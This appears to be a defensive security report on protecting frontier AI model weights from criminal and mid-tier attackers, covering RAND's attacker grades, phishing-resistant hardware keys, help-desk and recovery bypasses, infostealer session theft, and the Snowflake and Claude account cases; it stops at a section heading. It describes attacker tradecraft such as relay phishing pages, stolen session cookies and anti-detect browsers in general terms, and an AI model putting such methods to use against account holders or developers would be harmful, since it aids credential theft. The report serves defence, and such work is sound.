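# Security controls that defeat criminal and mid-tier attackers, what they cost, and where AI developers stand

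## The attackers, the target and the bar to be met

Companies that train large AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, store each trained model as a very large set of numbers called model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers therefore protect them with security controls, which are the rules, software and hardware that determine who can log in, what each account can reach and how data leaves the network. Hackers who work for a powerful state can get past many of these controls. But most attackers are criminals, hired intruders, corporate spies and bribed employees, who are less capable and mostly use methods that defenders already know. It is easier to work out how well a developer can stop this larger group, and at what cost, than how to stop the strongest states.

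### What a thief would take

The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, is the fullest public study of how to guard them, and it lists 38 ways to steal them. It focuses on the weights rather than the training data or the code because the weights combine everything expensive that goes into making a model. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI a reported $78 million, and training Gemini Ultra cost Google nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief also has to know the architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, but an engineer may be able to infer it from the weights.

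An attacker needs only one copy of a model, as Nevo, who worked on the RAND study, explained in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The developer monitors only its own service, so it can't see how a copy is used elsewhere, and further training can remove the refusals it built in. The developer also can't take the copy back. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model that spread online in March 2023 and a leak that the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024.

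Using a model creates more copies of its weights. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. The training cluster holds the weights in memory and saves them to storage during training. Inference servers, which answer users' requests, must load a full set. A cloud company that hosts the model for its own customers may hold more copies. A thief needs only the worst-guarded copy, and RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as one of 38 routes of attack.

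The defender is helped by the file's size, which makes it hard to move unnoticed, and by the developer's ability to gather its copies onto a few guarded systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with research know-how, which is held in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation.

### Five grades of attacker, five levels of defence

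RAND sorts attacks by the resources behind them into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It pairs each grade with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that would "likely thwart" those attacks.

| Grade | Who RAND has in mind | Skill, time and budget for one operation | What the matching level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: multifactor login, regular updates, commercial security products |
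| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority jobs | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: weights only on servers, hardware security keys, outside reviews |
| OC3 | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3: narrow interfaces to the weights, multi-party approval, an insider-threat programme |
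| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million | SL4: isolated storage, limits on output rate built into hardware |
| OC5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: completely isolated networks, purpose-built facilities |

Each grade includes the abilities of those below it, and each level includes the controls of those below.

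The scheme is less exact than it looks. RAND built it from documented attacks and interviews with 32 experts, but did not test whether a company with every SL3 control would repel an OC3 team. The experts agreed more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state grades, so the lower half of the table is better supported. RAND offers the lists of controls as a starting point, not as a standard.

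For a company without a government's help, a realistic bar lies at roughly OC2 to OC3, with SL3 as the matching defence. OC2 corresponds to the commodity attacker, a criminal who uses bought or widely available tools and picks whichever target is easiest. OC3 corresponds to the mid-tier attacker, who can pursue one chosen target for months but lacks the resources of a leading state agency. RAND does not list states under OC3, though a weaker state team on a million-dollar budget would fit the description. It does list dishonest employees. SL2 leaves them out, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. (Anthropic's ASL-3 protections cover a similar range of outsiders but exclude sophisticated insiders along with capable states.)

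SL3 assumes that the attacker already has some access the defender did not expect, whether as an employee, through an unknown software flaw or through long study of the system. Many of its controls follow from this assumption: fewer people with access, fewer programs that touch the weights, and two independent layers of security in case one fails. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gave a calculation for the first of these. If 50 employees can read the weights in full, and the company is 98% sure that each will not steal them, the chance that none does is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36%. The 98% is a guess, and the calculation treats the employees as independent of one another. But the number of people with access matters even at 99.5% confidence in each person, when the chance of at least one theft is about 22%.

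Eight to a dozen of the 38 attack routes are beyond criminals but open to states (RAND gives both figures). Security above SL3 requires a different kind of work. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes SL5 facilities with one-way data links and formally verified protocols. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. However, they thought a developer could carry out most of their urgent recommendations, which overlap heavily with SL3, within about a year.

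### One intrusion in five steps

Suppose an outside criminal sets out to steal a model's weights.

1. *Entry.* The intruder phones an engineer, poses as IT support and sends her to a fake login page that captures her password and one-time code. Phishing-resistant authentication acts here: a cryptographic key on her device answers only to the genuine site, so the fake page gets nothing it can reuse. Against an intruder who comes in through a software flaw, the control is fast patching.
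2. *A foothold.* Logged in as the engineer, the intruder wants access that will outlast her next password change. He can plant malware on her laptop, or authorise an application of his own inside the company's systems. Monitoring software on the laptop may catch the malware, and limits on which applications staff can authorise close off the other option.
3. *Wider access.* Her account probably cannot open the weights. The intruder searches chat logs and code for machine credentials, the keys that let one program use another, and for accounts with greater rights. Least privilege, which gives each person and program only the access a task needs, leaves him less to find.
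4. *Reaching the weights.* He gets hold of an account with some rights over the weight store. Under SL3 even authorised users work through an interface that resists copying, and two-party authorisation holds up any sensitive action until a second employee approves it.
5. *Copying them out.* Terabytes now have to cross the edge of the network. An egress limit caps where the data can go or how fast, which stretches the transfer and gives the monitoring team time to notice.

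Real intrusions skip steps. A bribed engineer may begin at the fourth, and a breached supplier can carry an intruder past the first two. Speed also varies widely. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a review of the break-ins that Google's incident-response firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, reports a median of 14 days before discovery. It also describes one criminal group gaining a foothold and passing it to another, sometimes in under 30 seconds. A security team that gives a small infection low priority may therefore find that a more dangerous group has already reached the third step.

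The five controls are also less independent than the list suggests, since one administrator's account may be able to switch off several of them.

### How intruders get in

Two annual reports give the best public figures on how attackers first get in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches at organisations in 145 countries, from November 2024 to October 2025. Mandiant's figures come from more than 500,000 hours of its own investigations in 2025, and count only those in which it could identify how the attacker got in. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported Mandiant's separate breakdown for cloud systems.

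| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Phishing by email (Verizon: also by text) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Live deception, often by phone | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Third parties | no equivalent | 5% | 17% |
| Insiders | excluded | 6% | 14% |

Another 10% of Mandiant's cases began with access that a different group had already gained, and 8% began with a compromised website or malicious advertisement.

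Verizon and Mandiant draw on very different samples, so their agreement on software flaws is reassuring. Verizon pools data from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. This year it also collected records in bulk from large extortion campaigns, which probably gives more weight in its data to flaws that criminals exploited at hundreds of companies at once. Mandiant's data comes from victims who call in a specialist firm, and technology companies were the largest group, at 17%.

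Stolen credentials were the first action in only 13% of breaches, but credential abuse occurred at some stage in 39%, more than any other method Verizon compared. This fits the third step of the intrusion above. The 13% figure reflects Verizon's decision this year to count live deception separately. Under the old method it would have been 16%, still well down from 22% the year before.

The two reports seem to conflict on third parties because they define the category differently. Verizon found third-party involvement in 48% of breaches, a measure that overlaps with every row of the table. Mandiant's 5% covers only cases in which the attacker broke into one organisation and used that access to enter another.

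Neither report gives separate figures for AI developers. Developers' model weights sit largely in data centres that staff reach through cloud accounts, so the last column is probably the closest guide. In that column, phone-based attacks are much more common than attacks through software flaws. Both samples end in 2025, before the past year's advances in using AI to find such flaws.

### What it means to defeat an attacker

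For this bar, defeating an attacker means making the theft fail or cost more than it yields, for most attackers of that grade. An occasional operation may still succeed, and RAND describes success at each level only as "likely".

Controls can deter many commodity attackers by raising the cost of an attack. Verizon found ransomware in 48% of breaches, but the median ransom was $139,875 and 69% of victims did not pay. With returns like these, a criminal has little reason to spend months on a hardened target when an easier one will do. A mid-tier attacker who has a buyer could make far more. If a stolen model that cost $200 million to train sold for even 1% of that, the thief would receive $2 million, twice the top OC3 budget. Raising the cost of the attack will not deter that thief, so the controls have to make the attempt fail.

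There is no publicly documented case of a criminal group breaking into a leading developer and stealing its weights, but this is weak evidence of good defences. Criminals usually want things they can turn into money quickly, such as personal data, a ransom or free computing. One campaign in Mandiant's review used the program XMRig to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Weights are hard to sell, and the developer's rivals would take a serious legal risk by buying them. Some thefts may also go unnoticed or undisclosed.

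A year with no publicly known theft is weak evidence that a developer's defences are good. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-defended developer has a 99% chance of such a year and a poorly defended one has a 90% chance, because so few criminals try. That year would then raise the odds that the defences are good by a factor of only 99/90, or 1.1. Criminals do steal valuable files from companies with strong security when they want them. RAND gives the example of the Lapsus$ group, which took source code from Microsoft in 2022. Better evidence comes from how the same controls have held up at companies that criminals attack every day.

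## Login methods that phishing cannot defeat

Most companies use multifactor authentication, which asks staff for a password and further proof, such as a code, a tap on a phone or a cryptographic key. A one-time code did not protect the engineer in the intrusion described above, but a cryptographic key would have.

### What a fake page obtains

A modern phishing page works as a relay. When the victim types login details into the fake page, the intruder enters them on the real site within seconds. If the real site requires a code, the fake page prompts the victim for it too. Login methods differ in what the victim can give away through this relay.

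| Login method | What the fake page obtains | What the intruder can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Password alone | The password | Log in whenever he likes, until she changes it |
| Password and texted code | Both | Log in once while the code is valid, which may be hours |
| Password and authenticator-app code | Both | Log in once, within about a minute |
| Password and push prompt | The password | Start a login and hope she taps "yes" on her phone |
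| Passkey | Nothing that works on the real site | Look for a way round the login |
| Hardware key | At most a password, useless without the key | Look for a way round the login, or steal the key itself |

An intruder can also get texted codes by persuading a phone company to transfer the victim's number to him. An authenticator app avoids this by generating codes on the phone itself, but the victim can still read one out or type it into a phishing page. A push prompt has no code to copy, but the victim's tap approves whichever login is waiting, which in a relay attack is the intruder's. Some prompts show the device and location behind the request, which gives an attentive user a chance to refuse.

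Passkeys and hardware keys use the same cryptography. A hardware key is a small device that holds its secret permanently. A passkey can live on a phone or laptop, and many passkeys synchronise across their owner's devices through an online account. Synchronised passkeys resist fake pages as well as hardware keys do, but anyone who takes over the account may be able to copy the passkeys. For staff who can reach model weights, a key that cannot leave its device is safer.

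### Why a relayed login fails

The shared technology is called FIDO2, and the part that runs in the browser is WebAuthn. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published the third version of WebAuthn in August 2026. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) specifies how to register a key and how to log in with it.

Registration happens once for each site:

1. The engineer opens her company's login page. The server sends her browser the site's identity, her account details and a random number called a challenge.
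2. She touches her key, and may also enter a PIN or give a fingerprint. The key creates a linked pair of numbers for that site alone: a private key, which it keeps, and a public key.
3. The browser sends the public key to the server, which stores it with her account. A thief who copies the server's database gets only public keys, and nobody can log in with those.

At each later login, the key proves that it holds the private half without revealing it:

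1. The server sends a fresh challenge.
2. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the address, or origin, of the page that asked for the login. The browser fills in the address itself, so the page cannot lie about it.
3. The key finds the private key registered for that site, waits for a touch, and signs. In symbols, the signature is Sign(private key, A ‖ SHA-256(C)). C is the browser's record, and SHA-256 is a function that reduces it to a short fingerprint. A is the key's own data, which includes a fingerprint of the site's domain, and ‖ means that the two are joined end to end.
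4. The server checks that the challenge is the one it just sent, that the address and domain are its own, and that the user touched the key. It then uses the stored public key to check the signature. If any check fails, so does the login.

An intruder can try to relay a login by opening the real login page, receiving a genuine challenge and passing it to his fake page. This normally fails because the engineer's browser will not let the fake page use a private key registered for another domain. If a fault let the key sign anyway, the browser's record would contain the fake address, and the server would reject it. If the intruder corrected the address, the fingerprint would change and the signature would no longer match. A signature saved from an earlier login would also fail because it would contain an old challenge.

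This works even if the engineer doesn't notice that the address is wrong. It depends on the browser working as the standard describes, so it doesn't protect against malware that controls her laptop.

### How much each method stops

Google has published the most detailed comparison of methods. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined attempts to break into Google accounts in early 2018. Google asks for extra proof when a login looks suspicious, and the researchers checked how often the intruder supplied it. Their data covered 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers targeting particular people. An attack counted as stopped if the intruder answered wrongly, skipped the challenge or gave up.

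| Extra proof | Bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% (±2) | too few cases |
| Texted code | 100% (±1) | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| Authenticator-app code | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | too few cases |
| Push prompt | 100% (±1) | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | 2 of 2 |

The perfect score for security keys is based on only about a dozen phishing attempts, judging by the 28-point margin of error. With no successes in a dozen attempts, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 22%. Google's *New research* (2019), the company's summary of the study, adds that nobody who relied solely on security keys fell for targeted phishing during the investigation, but Google did not say how many of those people attackers had targeted. The main reason to trust the keys is the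 design of the login exchange, and these results are consistent with it.

The figures for the other methods are firmer, but those methods protect poorly against a determined attacker. If each targeted attempt has a 10% chance of getting past a push prompt, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Google has investigated criminal groups that offered to break into a single account for about $750 and would keep trying for more than a month. That price is below the $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest grade of attacker.

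Google's figures come from personal accounts. The main study of company accounts is *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), by Meyer, Burt and colleagues at Microsoft. Microsoft specialists had reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and determined which ones intruders had entered. The researchers scaled up those counts to Microsoft's whole business customer base, using a method epidemiologists apply to under-reported conditions. They estimated that intruders had compromised 1.0071% of accounts without multifactor authentication and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22%.

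That figure probably overstates the protection somewhat. Companies that turn on multifactor authentication are likely to be more careful in other ways, and the study did not assign it at random. Many attacks on such a large population are also automated attempts with guessed or leaked passwords, which almost any second check will stop. Meyer and colleagues also examined a harder case, 7,861 accounts with multifactor authentication whose leaked passwords attackers had tried. The second check failed in 1.66% of cases with texted codes, 0.99% with app codes and 0.97% with app prompts. They gave no separate figure for hardware keys or passkeys.

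Almost any second factor therefore blocks most attempts by commodity attackers. A mid-tier attacker who wants one particular company can keep trying to relay codes and prompts until someone there makes a mistake. The attacks in both studies are at least four years old, and relay tools have had time to improve. Any improvement matters most for codes and prompts, because phishing-resistant logins give even a perfect relay no signature it can reuse.

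### One campaign against two companies

In the summer of 2022, the same kind of attack targeted two technology companies that used different login methods. One was Twilio, which sends text messages and login codes for other businesses. According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), intruders posing as its IT department sent hundreds of texts to current and former staff in mid-July, with links to copies of the company's login page. Some employees entered their login details, which the intruders used to reach internal tools and the data of 209 customers. Twilio concluded that the same group had probably also tricked an employee by phone in June.

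Cloudflare, which runs network and security services, faced a very similar attack on 20 July. In less than a minute, at least 76 employees received texts linking to a fake login page, whose web address the attackers had registered less than 40 minutes earlier (Cloudflare, 2022). Three employees entered their passwords. The page immediately sent these to the attackers through the messaging service Telegram and was built to ask for a one-time code next. But Cloudflare's staff had no codes to enter, because the company requires a hardware key for every application. Cloudflare saw in its logs that the attackers tried to log in with the correct passwords but could not get past the hardware key check.

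This is about the closest thing to a natural experiment in the public record, though the two companies differed in other ways. Twilio did not name the second factor its staff used, and Cloudflare sells some of the products it credits. Cloudflare also responded quickly. Staff began reporting the texts within about a minute, and two minutes later the security team confirmed that company devices could not reach the fake site. But Cloudflare took 48 minutes to reset the stolen passwords, far longer than an intruder needs to use a relayed code, and hardware keys protected the accounts in the meantime. Cloudflare said it had seen no successful phishing attack since it introduced the keys, and Twilio gave keys to all its employees after the breach.

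The break-in also exposed a weakness of texted codes unrelated to fake pages, which is that a company using them relies on the security of whoever delivers them. Twilio was one of two suppliers that carried texted codes for Okta, a company whose login service many businesses use. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* reports that Twilio told the company on 8 August that the intruders had reached data relevant to Okta, which then moved its texts to another carrier.

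### Training staff to spot fakes

Many companies try to prevent phishing by sending staff simulated phishing emails and giving a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The largest recent trial suggests that this achieves little. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego's health system, who received such emails over eight months of 2023. The health system randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups received different kinds of training after a click, and the fifth saw only an error page.

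On average, trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. The choice of bait mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. How often people clicked was not significantly linked to how recently they had completed their annual security course.

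Part of the explanation is that few people took the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The results agree with an earlier 15-month trial of about 14,000 corporate employees, which found no benefit from this kind of training.

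Slightly lowering each person's chance of clicking helps very little when the intruder needs only one victim. In a typical exercise in the San Diego trial, about 10% of recipients clicked. If 76 people received such a message, as happened at Cloudflare, and each decided independently, the chance that nobody clicked would be about 0.03%. Cutting the click rate by 1.7 points raises that chance to about 0.14%. Engineers at an AI developer may be harder to fool than hospital staff, and a click does not always lead to a stolen password, but neither difference is likely to make training work.

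Teaching people to report suspicious messages is more promising. Cloudflare credits a culture that doesn't punish mistakes, and it did not reprimand the three employees who gave away their passwords. Fast reports gave its security team time to act against the rest of the campaign. The San Diego trial measured clicks and lessons, so its disappointing results are not evidence against training people to report.

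### Ways round the key, and how to close them

An intruder who cannot defeat a hardware key will look for a way to log in without one, and the simplest place to look is the "try another way" link. Companies keep a weaker method there because people lose their keys or leave them at home. In Google's data on users with two-factor login, 67% of requests for a security key ended in a successful login, compared with 82% for texted codes. Almost nobody who used the key failed, so the rest skipped the request or gave up. If the weaker method is a texted code, a fake page can claim that the key is not working and ask for the code.

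The fix is to give each person at least two keys and turn off every weaker method. Google partially applied this to ordinary users in 2018. If an account had a phone or other device attached, Google accepted only proof from a device and did not offer an easier question after a failed attempt.

A company can meet a recognised standard without closing this gap. *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, sets three levels of login assurance for the US standards agency NIST. At the middle level, services must offer a phishing-resistant option, but they can still allow texted codes as well. The US government set a stricter rule for its own agencies, requiring them to use only phishing-resistant login by the end of the 2024 fiscal year, according to Federal News Network's *NIST SP 800-63-4*.

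Account recovery creates the same problem but is easier to overlook, because staff rarely think of it as a way to log in. A service may let someone who has lost a key use a printed recovery code or a link sent to a backup email address. A phisher can ask for the code on a fake page, and may already control the email account. In the Google study, phishers got past 8% of challenges that sent a code to a backup address. A company can avoid most recoveries by registering a spare key for each employee. For the rest, it should check identity at least as strictly as when it first issued the key, preferably in person, and notify the employee through every known channel. A waiting period before the new login can reach anything sensitive gives the real employee time to object.

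Employees who lose a security key often regain access through a help desk, which an attacker can call while posing as an employee. The caller may claim to be travelling, to have lost the key and to have an urgent deadline. Personal details such as job title, manager and date of birth are poor proof of identity because an attacker can collect them beforehand. Mandiant's figures for live deception also include calls to ordinary employees, so they do not show how many intruders went through a help desk.

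A help desk can defend itself by not letting the agent who takes a call decide alone whether to reset a login. The agent hangs up and calls the number on file, and a manager who knows the employee confirms the request on video. For accounts that can reach model weights, the software should also require a second employee to approve the reset. AI can now imitate voices and faces, so collecting a replacement key in person is safer than any call. These rules are inferred from how the attack works, and there is much less evidence for them than for the keys. They also fail if a senior person can demand an exception.

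An intruder who gets into an account once may be able to register his own key or phone and pass every login check from then on as a legitimate user. The Twilio intruders did something similar when they registered additional devices on the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for login codes. WebAuthn does not prevent this, because the standard lets a site register a new key for someone who has logged in with only a password. The login vendor Avatier also points out that phishing-resistant login does not protect the step where a service links a new device to an account.

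Companies should therefore require an existing key before anyone can add another, and alert the employee each time. New staff have no existing key, so in W3C's workplace example the employer mails them one it has already set up and sends a temporary PIN separately. WebAuthn also lets a server verify a key's make and type and see whether a passkey can synchronise. A company can use this information to accept only the keys it issues. Checking the computer too makes a stolen login less useful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists domain-bound hardware keys among the protections for its model weights, and says that only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems containing the weights.

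The remaining gap is any application that the key does not cover. Most companies use single sign-on, in which staff log in once to a central service that gives them access to other applications. Requiring a strong key for that login protects only the applications connected to the service. Old internal tools, test systems and accounts that one team bought for itself may still accept a password. Some connected applications also keep their original password page, which lets an intruder bypass the central login.

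Cloudflare put an access service in front of its older applications, so staff must use a hardware key even where the application doesn't support one. The service also records every login in one place and can cut off a user whose account looks compromised. A company that copies this first needs a complete list of its applications, and then has to disable their local passwords and block connections that bypass the access service. It should start with code repositories, cloud administration and anything that can read the model weights. Programs that log in without a person need separate controls, because no one is there to touch a key.

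Even complete coverage protects only the login itself. Afterwards the service issues a session token, which malware on the engineer's computer can steal. The fake Cloudflare page was also designed to download remote-control software after an employee entered a login code, but no employee got that far. Anthropic makes holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session is useful.

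## Infostealer malware and stolen login sessions

After an engineer logs in with her hardware key, the service issues a session token, usually a long string of characters that her browser stores as a cookie and sends with each later request. The server matches the token to her account, so she can open pages and files without touching the key again until the session ends.

A server responds to anyone who sends a user's session cookie as it would to that user. Birgisson and Monsen (2023), in *Device-Bound Session Credentials*, trace this weakness to how cookies work. A browser can only store a cookie and send it back, which requires reading it, so malware running with the browser's rights can read it too. The security researcher Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials*, calls the theft "a simple copy and paste operation". An intruder who copies the cookie into his own browser doesn't have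 to log in, so the strength of the original login makes no difference.

### From a pirated game to a company's cloud

Infostealers are malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and other credentials from a computer and sends them to a criminal. The person who spreads the malware is often not the one who uses what it collects. The trade usually runs like this:

1. *Infection.* The victim downloads a pirated game, a cracked program or a fake installer. Some criminals aim at software developers. TechRadar's *'This marks a sophisticated evolution'* describes fake Apple support chats, hosted on Anthropic's own site and promoted through Google adverts, that tricked Mac developers into pasting malicious commands.
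2. *Copying.* The malware reads the files and memory where browsers keep passwords and cookies, and sends the contents to the criminal's server. It can also wait for the victim to log in to more accounts, as Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, explain.
3. *Sale.* A seller packages the data from each machine as a "log" and offers it on a criminal forum or Telegram. Many sellers run weekly or monthly subscriptions and give some logs away to attract customers.
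4. *Selection.* The buyer runs a program that searches thousands of logs for one company or service.
5. *Use.* The buyer loads the cookies into an "anti-detect" browser, made for using stolen sessions without triggering security checks. He can route his traffic through a computer near the victim, so that the service does not notice a sudden change of country.

If one of those cookies opens a company's email or cloud console, the buyer doesn't need a phishing call or a fake login page. Whoever infected the machine may be a commodity attacker who doesn't know where the victim works, but a mid-tier attacker targeting a particular AI developer can search the data stolen in thousands of such infections for that company's staff.

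Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined a batch of logs that appeared free on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The logs held data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta searched them for login tokens and checked which tokens had passed their expiry dates.

| Provider | Machines with a token | Different tokens | Not yet expired on 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4,144 | 9,829 | 94% |
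| Microsoft | 1,753 | 2,491 | 71% |
| Anthropic | 404 | 561 | 29% |
| Amazon | 245 | 349 | 73% |
| Notion | 86 | 90 | 88% |
| Cursor | 26 | 32 | 50% |

Okta did not report trying the tokens, and some would have failed because a service can cancel a token before its expiry date. The Google, Microsoft and Amazon rows also mix work and personal accounts, so the table does not show how many employers the batch exposed. Okta counted OpenAI's tokens separately because they use an encrypted format. It found 2,937 tokens in that format, most of them OpenAI's. A thief can replay an encrypted token without decrypting it. Okta sells a product that detects stolen sessions, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the counts are simple to make.

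### When the infected computer is at home

A company can control what runs on the laptops it issues, but not what an employee's family installs on a home computer. If the employee checks work email on that computer, it holds a session token for the employer's systems. It may hold work passwords even if the employee never logs in to work there, because browsers can sync saved passwords across all devices on the same personal account. A contractor who uses one personal computer for several clients can expose all of them through a single infection.

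Attackers also move deliberately from personal to company systems. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes North Korean intruders who used deception to exploit such a connection and then reached the company's cloud. Compromised identities played a part in 83% of the compromises Google Cloud examined in the second half of 2025. That figure covers phone deception and stolen application tokens as well as infostealers.

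### The thefts from Snowflake's customers

Snowflake is a cloud company whose customers store and analyse large data sets on its systems. Between February and October 2024, a small group of criminals used stolen credentials to enter the accounts of at least 165 customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*. They downloaded terabytes of data, including billions of customer records, and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The targets included Ticketmaster, LendingTree and Neiman Marcus, and the group also took call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported.

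Mandiant investigated many of the thefts and traced each one to a customer's stolen credentials, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had broken into Snowflake's own systems. Most of the credentials came from old infostealer infections, some dating back to 2020, and about 80% of the accounts had credentials that had leaked before. In some cases the infected computer belonged to a contractor who also used it for personal activities.

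The accounts had no multifactor authentication, their owners had not changed the leaked passwords, and no rule limited which networks could connect. Fixing any one of these would probably have kept out a thief who had only an old password. Snowflake has since made multifactor authentication mandatory for all accounts, according to Krebs on Security's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026).

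The group collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms, or about $15,000 for each organisation it entered, while the victim companies lost over $9.5 million. One member, Connor Moucka, pleaded guilty in August 2026, and another, the soldier Cameron Wagenius, was sentenced in September. The group used ordinary methods to copy terabytes of data, and a leading model's weights are also on that scale. The case shows that criminals with old passwords can steal this much data when there are no other defences. It does not show that they could have moved one huge file unnoticed, because they took the data from many accounts over several months.

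### The thefts of Claude sessions

The Snowflake thieves needed passwords that still worked. In the summer of 2026, another attacker used infostealer data to take over users' sessions on Claude, Anthropic's AI service. Because the users had already logged in, two-factor login gave no protection.

On 4 August, Grant De Swardt, an independent AI consultant in Britain, saw his Claude usage climbing though he was not working that day. The next day he disabled everything he had connected to Claude, but his usage still rose, at one point from 45% to 55% of his allowance. OODA Loop's *Hackers are stealing Claude tokens from subscribers* relays the account he gave to the news site TechCrunch.

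Anthropic told him that someone had used a compromised session to create new access tokens for Claude Code, its programming tool. Сизов (2026), in *Хакери крадуть токени Claude у передплатників*, a Ukrainian summary of the TechCrunch article, adds that an unauthorised service had probably been running other people's work through the account. Anthropic could not determine how the service got in. The evidence fitted either stolen session data or the owner having connected the account to an outside service, so this case may not have begun with an infostealer.

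In late August, Anthropic emailed affected customers about a wider campaign. It named the malware as Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed on Windows, and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs. All are general-purpose infostealers with no special connection to Claude. One customer traced the infection to a pirated game from a Russian underground forum, according to *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026). *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections* (Kovacs) reports that Anthropic believed an attacker had begun picking Claude sessions out of data that infostealers had already collected, which matches the selection step of the trade described above.

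The attacker mainly used up the victims' paid allowances of computing time. Some customers had also set their accounts to buy more credit automatically, so a thief could have triggered further purchases, according to Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (2026). Criminal services resell such access well below the normal price. An intruder with an open session could presumably have read the victim's conversations too, but Anthropic's notice described only the use of the accounts.

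Anthropic signed out the stolen sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised. It also told customers to remove the malware before changing any passwords. The order matters because an infected computer gives the thief a new cookie at the next login. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* also notes this problem.

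De Swardt's case shows another way for a thief to keep access after a sign-out. Claude's button for logging out everywhere covers browsers, phones and desktop apps. Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?* gives a separate step for deleting Claude Code tokens, so a customer who uses only the button may leave a thief's token working. Any company that responds to a stolen session must also find whatever the intruder created while logged in.

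These accounts belonged to customers, and nothing in the case suggests that the attacker came close to accessing Anthropic's model weights. But the same malware on an Anthropic engineer's computer would collect cookies for Anthropic's internal systems just as easily.

### Keeping infostealers off work computers

Infostealers are best stopped before they run, because then no token leaves the machine. Software allowlisting does this by letting the operating system run only programs the company has approved, rather than blocking only those known to be harmful. The system recognises approved programs by a digital signature or a fingerprint of the file. A pirated game with hidden malware would not be approved, so it would not start. Okta recommends allowlisting against infostealers but gives no figure for how many infections it prevents.

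Allowlisting is hardest to apply to engineers, who need it most, because they constantly run code that they or their colleagues have just written and install packages written by strangers. A company can exempt certain folders or tools, but malware can then run there too. The fake Apple support chats exploited a different gap by having the victim paste malicious commands into the Mac's own command window, which any company that employs programmers will have approved. Browser extensions pose a similar problem because they run inside an approved browser, so the company needs a separate allowlist for them.

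### Admitting only company computers

Allowlisting protects only the computers that a company manages, but the company can block logins from all others. It installs a private key on each laptop it issues, and its login service checks that a device holds one of these keys before letting it log in. The contractors' computers in the Snowflake case would have failed this check. Anthropic's rule that only company-managed devices can log in to systems containing the weights should likewise keep home computers from holding a session for those systems.

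If a service checks the laptop only at login, a cookie copied from an approved laptop will work on any computer, because the thief doesn't log in. To prevent this, the company has to check the device on every request, usually by sending all traffic through a gateway that requires the laptop's key for each new connection, so the copied cookie is useless without the key. Companies often find this easy for their own internal tools and harder for services they buy, which may accept connections from anywhere.

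### How long a stolen token stays useful

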